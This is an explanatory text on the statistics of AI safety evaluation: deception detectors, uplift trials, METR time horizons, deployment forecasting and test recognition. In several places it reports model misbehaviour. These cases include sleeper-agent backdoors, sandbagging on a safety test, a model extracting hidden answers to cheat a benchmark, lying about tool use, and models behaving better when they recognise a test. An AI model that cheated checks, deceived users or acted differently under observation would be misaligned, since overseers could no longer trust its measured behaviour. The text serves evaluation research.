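In the MLCommons benchmark, nine people each labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.54 for whether the response treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave practical help. These two ratings determine the final verdict of safe or unsafe, for which reliability was 0.88. Only the top score on either scale makes a response unsafe, so people who disagree about the lower scores can still reach the same verdict. One person then labelled the other 819 responses. The verdict was fairly reproducible on the 40 shared responses, but this check doesn't measure the error rate of the person who labelled the rest.

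Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Four raters agreed on that count with an alpha of 0.834, but three were language models and the fourth was Caban. Caban notes in another context that raters can agree closely while all measuring the wrong thing.

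### What an alarm means

A *detector* checks a system for a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deception, often while the system is in use. Developers may want to know how often the system misbehaves or whether a given alarm is real.

Most of the fraud judge's alarms were false when harm was rare, and the same is true of a better detector. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1 percent. Among 100,000 responses, only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9 percent, will be real. The table adds a higher and a lower base rate:

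| Deceptive responses | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 percent |

Such a detector can still be useful, because a reviewer who reads the 1,094 flagged responses will find nearly all the deception in a set of 100,000. But a developer who shut down a system or reported an incident after each alarm would usually be responding to a false alarm. The false positive rate would have to be below 0.1 percent for half of the alarms to be real at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 honest responses without one false alarm, by the rule of three.

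The alarm rate is an even weaker guide to how common deception is. Suppose developers estimated the 1 percent false positive rate from 10 false alarms among 1,000 honest responses. The exact 95 percent interval for that rate is 0.5 to 1.8 percent, so an alarm rate of 1.09 percent would be compatible with anything from no deception to about 1 deceptive response in 150.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) measured both error rates in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and flags a response if the sum exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained probes on simple examples, including responses from a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic scenarios, such as one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately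 underperformed on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses.

These are good results, and the test scenarios differed from the training examples. But the 1 percent false positive rate applies to ordinary chat unrelated to deception. Honest answers about insider trading, or in a game that involves bluffing, may trigger more false alarms. If the false positive rate in use were 3 percent, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 9 to 3 percent at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The researchers considered current probes insufficient as a robust defence.

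### Where the known cases come from

To measure a detector's sensitivity, researchers need cases they know to be deceptive. Confirmed cases of spontaneous deception by a model are scarce, so researchers usually create cases by instructing a model to deceive, placing it in a situation that encourages deception, or training it to misbehave.

Labels are clearest when researchers train the misbehaviour into a model, because they know what they trained it to do. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) used models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared. Their probes scored a random case of misbehaviour higher than a random normal case more than 99 percent of the time. They cautioned that the result may not carry over to models that become deceptive without being trained to. Deliberate training may leave an unusually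 clear trace in the activations, and natural deception might be subtler or take several forms.

A ranking score of 99 percent also does not determine a detector's error rates in practice. A detector with that score can still miss every positive case at every threshold that keeps the false positive rate below 1 percent, and a monitor for rare behaviour would need such a threshold.

Missed detections matter most when developers treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a response is honest. If a detector catches 95 percent of deceptive responses and falsely flags 1 percent of honest ones, the absence of an alarm cuts the odds that a response is deceptive about 20-fold. If it catches only 40 percent of deceptive responses that arise naturally, the odds fall by less than half. Positive controls for failed searches have the same limitation, since a search that finds planted cases may still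 miss natural ones.

A large number of responses can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A thousand deceptive responses from one trained model provide a good deal of evidence about that model but little about others. If the claim is about models in general, each model counts as one trial, or even each training method when several models share one. If a detector works on 9 of 10 independently made models, the exact 95 percent interval for its detection rate is 55 to nearly 100 percent, however many responses each model gave.

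Researchers can make these tests more informative by creating misbehaving models in several ways and keeping some of the methods out of the detector's training. They also need harmless models that went through similar training. If only the misbehaving models have had extra training, a detector that merely recognises extra training will get a perfect score.

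## Trials and baselines with human participants

A language model can score well on questions about laboratory work and still be little help to someone doing that work. To measure how much it helps, evaluators compare people who have access to it with people who do not, and call the difference in their results *uplift*. If 10 of 100 people complete a task using the internet alone, and 15 of another 100 complete it using the internet and a chatbot, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

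Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it lets researchers compare tasks with different kinds of scores. If nobody in the control group succeeds but somebody with the chatbot does, the ratio is infinite. They treat that as a warning that the system has given people an ability they lacked. But in a small trial, an infinite ratio can easily occur by chance. If each group has ten people, and everyone has a 6.6 percent chance of success with or without the chatbot, the ratio will be infinite 25 percent of the time.

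They also want evaluators to test the AI system on its own, to see whether the people added anything to its answers. This works when the task is to write a plan, but not when it is laboratory work, because a chatbot cannot carry out the physical steps.

### Randomization and the primary endpoint

Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't would give a poor estimate of uplift, because more motivated or more able people may be more likely to use one. A randomized trial assigns the chatbot at random, so any difference in ability between the groups is due to chance, which a confidence interval accounts for.

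Before the trial starts, researchers should choose a *primary endpoint*, the one outcome by which they will judge it. Otherwise they can measure many outcomes and emphasise the best one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with this design, which the researchers describe as the largest of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers set goals for the participants but gave no instructions for reaching them.

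Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but language models were blocked. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their samples did not. The researchers made two late changes, replacing the planned significance test and lowering the pass mark for virus production. They made both before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen either change to favour one group.

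### What the trial leaves open

Four of the 77 participants who could use language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who could use only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.759).

This result falls far short of showing that language models have no effect. A 95 percent interval for the difference, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two groups, runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with language models to 6.9 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with language models doubling the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.5 percent, which would mean 69 more successes for every 1,000 similar novices who tried.

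Hong and colleagues report the interval as a ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, but what the trial rules out depends on the scale used. They designed it to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, which is a difference of 21.6 percentage points or a ratio of 2.15. The interval for the difference excludes 21.6 points, but the interval for the ratio includes 2.15. The trial is therefore good evidence against a 21.6-point increase in the success rate, but poor evidence against a doubling of a low success rate.

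The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. Experts and forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated the success rates, predicting 12 and 27 percent. At the planned success rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90 percent power. With a control rate of only 6.6 percent, it had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds, which corresponds to a rise to 12.3 percent. Reaching 90 percent power would have taken about 440 people per group.

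Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing for equivalence, using a stated largest tolerable difference, instead of reporting that two groups did not differ significantly. For a safety claim, only the upper limit of the interval matters. The trial rules out a fivefold increase, their example of a worrying effect, but ruling out a doubling would require a larger trial.

They also want 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect of concern, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The number of participants needed depends heavily on how often people succeed unaided. Detecting a fivefold increase takes just over 50 people per group if 6.6 percent of the control group succeeds, but about 470 if only 1 percent does.

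### Evidence from the individual tasks

Growing cells was much easier than the other core tasks. Of the people with language models, 69 percent managed it, compared with 55 percent of the control group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025).

The comparison with the smaller p-value is less trustworthy. Randomization made the groups comparable at the start, but the people who stayed to the end may not be. If a chatbot kept struggling participants from giving up, for example, its group would contain more weak participants at the end. Hong and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on all 153 people and counted the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the sequence. They did not correct for testing four individual tasks, and a p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence when it is the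 smallest of four.

After the results were in, they combined all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model, which shares information between tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that people with language models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent *credible interval* is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the model and its prior are right. The upper limit matches that of the earlier ratio interval by coincidence. The model gives a probability of 85.5 percent that language models help at all.

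This finding does not contradict the primary result, because it concerns success at single tasks and the primary endpoint required success at three. However, it rests on more assumptions. Five tasks are a small sample for describing a typical task, participants chose which tasks to spend time on, and some tasks became available only after others. An analysis that researchers choose after seeing disappointing data is also more useful for suggesting the next trial than for answering the current trial's question.

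Participants with language models also tended to get further before they stopped. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in that group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers recorded. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

### Experts and later models

The participants were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial supports claims about people with similar backgrounds. Experts would be better at spotting wrong answers, which could make a language model more useful to them, but they also have less room to improve. If 80 percent of experts succeed unaided, the ratio of assisted to unaided success rates cannot exceed 1.25. Only a trial with experts could show which effect is larger.

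It is just as doubtful that the result applies to later models. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. A model that made fewer of these errors would remove one obstacle, and Hong and colleagues cite newer biology systems that make fewer. Other obstacles would remain, such as the need for manual skill to keep cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

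Participants' skill in using language models may matter too. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with access to language models never uploaded an image for analysis. But the people who used the models most did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone would not necessarily have helped.

The treatment changed during the trial, because participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is better evidence about uplift in the summer of 2025, when strong scores on biology benchmarks had led many people to expect more uplift than the trial found.

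Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression to earlier trials and using it to predict the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores. This would be much cheaper than repeating the trials, but each trial of one set of models supplies only one uplift estimate, often with a wide interval. The regression would therefore have very little data until researchers have run many comparable trials.

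### The time horizon

Human performance can also serve as a baseline for AI systems that work alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that it describes the amount of human labour a system can replace, not how long the system can work by itself.

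The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. People attempt the tasks to establish their lengths, and each AI model then attempts every task several times. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's time horizon, the fitted curve gives the probability of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the predicted probability of success is one half. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is roughly 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6. With those values, the model should succeed on 82 percent of one-hour tasks and 37 percent of 30-hour tasks, and its 80 percent time horizon is about 70 minutes.

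A model with a 50 percent success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Adding tasks would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than repeating attempts at the same tasks, as with the benchmarks whose results vary mainly between questions.

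Long tasks are the scarcest. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer, but it had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the other 26. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, the earlier suite had only 14 tasks even in the range from one to four hours, which leading models were passing through in 2025. In the discussion of another post, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors said the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

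### What the interval contains

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples task families (groups of similar tasks), then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The interval therefore accounts for random variation in the model's attempts and in the selection of tasks.

These intervals are already wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, the interval is 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that model to its chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the models are equally capable. Both models attempted the same suite, so evaluators could draw the same tasks for both in each repetition and compute an interval for the ratio of their horizons. This comparison should be more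 precise, for the same reason that pairing helps with benchmark scores.

The calculation treats the human times as exact and the shape of the curve as correct. METR (2026) examined how much these assumptions matter. One test counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 50 percent time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

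A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's time horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the change came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

The human times are the least certain part of METR's time horizon estimates. METR estimates that 80 percent of measured times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of the estimates used for tasks without a measured time are within a factor of four. These errors do not simply cancel, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded time is too high. Many of the suite's longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than recorded. Correcting for this might lower the horizons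 of leading models by about 30 percent, but the study's uncertainty range runs from no reduction to 60 percent.

Most of the alternatives produced horizons inside the original interval. That is reassuring about the order of magnitude, but it does not mean that the interval accounts for errors in the human times. If those errors have inflated Claude Opus 4.6's results enough to require a 30 percent reduction, the interval should move too, from 5.3–66 hours to about 3.7–46 hours.

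### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators also have to decide which attempts count as successes. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depended on how the evaluators treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
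|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the fitted curve had little to constrain it.

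The three ways of scoring cheating estimate different things, as do the ways of scoring "inconclusive" answers in fingerprint studies. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules. This can understate its ability, because a model that cheated might have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means, but copying an answer is poor evidence that it could have worked the answer out. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as on the rest.

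METR considered none of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Publishing all three was still useful, because a reader who saw only "5 to 40 hours" would not have known that a different scoring rule could raise the estimate more than twentyfold.

The main sources of uncertainty in a time horizon compare as follows:

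| Source | In the interval? | Estimated effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Yes | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the curve | No | Up to 35 percent lower for recent models |
| Errors in human times | No | Perhaps 30 percent lower for leading models |
| Treatment of cheating | No | More than twentyfold for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Longer tasks would help with the first two. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended work. One open-ended task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs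 useful. Measuring human times becomes very expensive at these lengths, since a single attempt at a 40-hour task occupies an expert for a week.

### What a human baseline has to report

A *human baseline* is the performance of people on the same tasks as an AI system, and readers need to know who those people were. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended leading universities. But they are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a capable new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

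How long a task takes depends on who does it, which affects comparisons between benchmarks and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and 35 percent of those estimated at four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI systems can do in practice. Real tasks are messier than tasks with automatic scoring, but the time estimates may also assume people with different experience. If a task takes an OpenAI researcher three hours and would take a newcomer a whole day, an agent that fails it has failed a three-hour task on one scale and a day-long task on the other.

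Pay can change the results even when participants are equally skilled. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. An hourly wage gives participants little financial reason to hurry, while a fee for each completed task gives them a reason to abandon the hard ones. A report should therefore describe both the pay and the instructions, such as METR's request that participants finish as quickly as possible.

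Results also depend on the tools participants use, especially AI tools. A forum post, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, points out that the people who attempted the suite's machine-learning research tasks could use language models. If a model's help cuts a person's time on a task from eight hours to four, the evaluator records a four-hour task, and any AI system that completes it gets a shorter horizon. As these tools improve, human times will go out of date, as the norms of psychological tests do. A similar problem arises in a trial when people in the control group use AI anyway. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' control group reported occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

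Dropouts can distort a baseline more than anything else. METR usually estimates how long a task takes humans from the geometric mean of the successful times, which for n people is the nth root of the product of their times. Suppose ten people attempt a task. Four finish, in 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours, and the other six give up after 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.5 hours, even though most of the group worked for 8 hours without finishing. An AI system that completes the task would be credited with a 3.5-hour task, so its time horizon would be underestimated. The participants' unfamiliarity with each project biases the time horizon upward.

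Medical researchers deal with unfinished cases by *censoring*, in which they record that a person had not succeeded by the time observation stopped. Hong and colleagues did this when they compared how quickly the two groups completed each task. In the example with ten people, censoring would put the median time at more than 8 hours. METR says its statistical model does not yet account for failed human attempts. Evaluators can publish how many people started each task, how many finished, and when the others stopped, so that readers can judge the effect of unfinished attempts.

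## Evidence from deployment

Even a large test with a perfect judge can give the wrong harm rate for a system in use, because users may send a different mix of requests. Suppose a chatbot responds harmfully to 2 percent of hostile requests, meaning those from people trying to cause harm, and to 0.01 percent of ordinary ones. An evaluator who tests it on equal numbers of both will measure a rate of

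0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 1 percent.

If only 0.1 percent of real requests are hostile, the rate in use is

0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.012 percent,

which is about 84 times lower. In a million real requests, the chatbot would give about 20 harmful responses to hostile requests and 100 to ordinary ones. Most of the harm would come from the group on which it did far better in the test.

Developers often test on difficult requests on purpose. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company cautions that error rates on its hardest safety prompts do not represent average traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give both kinds of rate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4:

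| Unsafe content | Rate on hard prompts | Rate in ChatGPT use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9 percent | 0.014 percent | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7 percent | 0.110 percent | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7 percent | 0.039 percent | about 150 |

The model did worst on violence in the test, but in deployment it produced unsafe sexual content eight times as often as unsafe violent content. The ratio of test rate to deployment rate differs so much between categories that no single conversion factor would turn test rates into deployment rates.

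### Reweighting

An evaluator who has measured the harm rate for each group of requests can multiply each rate by the group's share of real traffic and add up the results, as in the calculation that gave 0.012 percent. This *reweighting* works if the evaluator knows the shares, if each group's harm rate is the same in deployment as in the test, and if the test includes every type of request that matters.

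Small errors in these assumptions can change the estimate substantially. If 1 percent of real requests are hostile instead of 0.1 percent, the overall rate of harmful responses is 0.030 percent. The rate is also 0.030 percent if the share is right but attackers discover a technique that works 20 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. If 1 request in 1,000 is of a type that nobody tested, and the chatbot responds harmfully to half of those, the rate is about 0.062 percent, five times the original estimate. Better logs can correct the shares, but correcting them doesn't provide a harmful-response rate for an untested type of request.

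Reweighting can also leave very little useful data. Suppose the evaluator tests 500 hostile and 500 ordinary requests. The chatbot will probably respond harmlessly to all 500 ordinary requests, in which case the upper bound on its harm rate for ordinary requests would be 0.6 percent. Ordinary requests make up 99.9 percent of traffic, so the bound on the overall rate would also be about 0.6 percent, 50 times the true figure. To estimate the harm rate for ordinary requests with a standard error of one-fifth of that rate, the evaluator would need to test about 250,000 of them.

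Yu and colleagues propose a simple form of reweighting for safety benchmarks. They multiply the share of prompts in a category that a model did not refuse by that category's share of real requests. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on a benchmark called AIR 2024 and the mix of requests in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. Their formula gives:

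| Category | Not refused in the test | Share of WildChat | Expected per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2 percent | 0.05 percent | 11 |
| Hate | 4.9 percent | 0.14 percent | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4 percent | 0.79 percent | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2 percent | 5.93 percent | about 9,000 |

The last two rows of the published table instead list about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. These results do not follow from the formula, and they reverse the order of the two categories. Even the corrected figures are rough, because they depend on the assumptions that the benchmark's prompts about violence are as hard to handle safely as users' own requests about violence, and that every response other than a refusal does harm.

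Changing the weights also cannot correct for changes in the system. A developer might test a model that gives one answer and then release a product that generates many answers and picks the highest-scoring one. *The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) uses success rates for small numbers of answers to calculate the range of possible rates for larger numbers. For one coding model, the success rates when choosing among one to eight answers were compatible with anything from 19 to 99 percent when choosing among 100. The actual figure was 72 percent. Fitas presents the ends of that range as possibilities and does not claim that they are typical.

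### Benchmark prompts and ordinary requests

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations, using two measures of similarity. One compares the words that prompts share, giving rare words more weight, and the other uses a neural network to compare their meaning. Identical prompts score 1 on both. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. Between benchmark prompts and real queries, the average was less than a third as high, at 0.057 by words and 0.055 by meaning.

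This is good evidence that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, though any collection on a narrow subject would probably give a similar result. On other measures in the same study, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from the real queries. Differences in wording also don't show how much a model's harm rate would differ.

The larger limitation is that ordinary traffic differs from attack traffic. AdvBench could be very unlike everyday queries and still closely resemble what criminals ask, as its designers intended. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

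### Replaying real conversations

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described evaluations based on an earlier model's traffic. Williams and colleagues have since used these evaluations to make forecasts and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

Researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, delete everything after each message, and have the new model write the next response. Automated judges then check the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of responses flagged is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same judges on the new model's real conversations.

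The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information and published only aggregate results. The researchers included only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, API traffic, and any conversation with an attached file. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT use. Hostile requests may be rarer in this sample than in ChatGPT use overall, because someone planning a crime has good reason to withhold permission or use a Temporary Chat.

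### How accurate the forecasts were

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better or worse than that. These are rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
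| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast predicted a decrease in this behaviour, but it became three times as common, and the forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21.

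Williams and colleagues also tried to use OpenAI's hard prompts to predict which behaviours would become more or less common. Among 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed conversations gave the right direction in 12 and hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the predicted change was zero. Without those three cases, replayed conversations have a much smaller advantage, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 for hard prompts.

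A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations beat this forecast on 11 of 20 behaviours but was no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the simpler forecast on 8 of 11. But a developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet know which behaviours those will be.

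OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but this is only partly true of the published ones. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Later they corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look like worse predictors than they were. The replayed conversations' advantage over hard prompts had a p-value of 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the correction. Only the March forecasts could have informed the release decision, and in those the replayed conversations did not predict significantly better than either alternative.

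To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own users' messages. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they ran the model with different software from the live product, and have since fixed this.

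Changes in what users asked caused smaller errors, but all four releases were similar models in the same product within eight months. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a major change in what a model can do. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. The observed rates for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks in March and might have been different in another fortnight.

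Agreement between forecast and outcome also does not show that the judges are accurate. A judge that misses half of all lies will halve both the forecast and the observed rate, so the two will still match.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including the failure.

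Replaying is harder for agents because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and used a third model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison covers employees' work, which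 may differ a good deal from customers' work.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators cannot see a developer's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They compared the predicted rates for five OpenAI models with the rates in real use, and about 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of 11. If the predicted rate is 10 per 100,000, the actual rate could therefore be 1 or 100. The predictions can separate common failures from rare ones but are too rough for most release decisions.

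For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested with both WildChat and recent ChatGPT conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with the ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were also right 64 percent of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. This is another case of missing request types, because people in 2023 could not ask ChatGPT to do work it could not yet do.

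### When the model recognises the test

Even a perfectly representative set of requests can give the wrong rate if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it takes to be real and 1 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its measured rate is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 percent.

If it mistakes 5 percent of real cases for tests, its rate in use is about 9.6 percent.

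Test recognition can also make training look more effective than it was. If the same model had recognised only 20 percent of tests before some training, its measured rate of misbehaviour would have been 8.2 percent. The fall to 2.8 percent would look like a two-thirds reduction, although the model had only become better at recognising tests.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a written policy against scheming before it acted, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that a greater ability to recognise tests may have affected these results. For recognition to explain the whole fall, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97 percent of the tests and never misbehave in those.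 That seems unlikely, but recognition could still explain part of the fall.

The size of the problem depends heavily on how researchers measure awareness. Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 99 to 100 percent | 5.4 percent |
| The model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored | 62 to 76 percent | 0.12 percent |
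| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1 to 27 percent | 0.018 percent |

The top row measures an ability, since the researchers asked the question directly. The model may not consider the question unprompted, or act on the answer if it does. The bottom row is more direct evidence of awareness but includes only what the model writes down. For GPT-5, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports 48 percent for reasoning about grading and 14 percent for awareness of an alignment test. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in Apollo's tests than it would in deployment.

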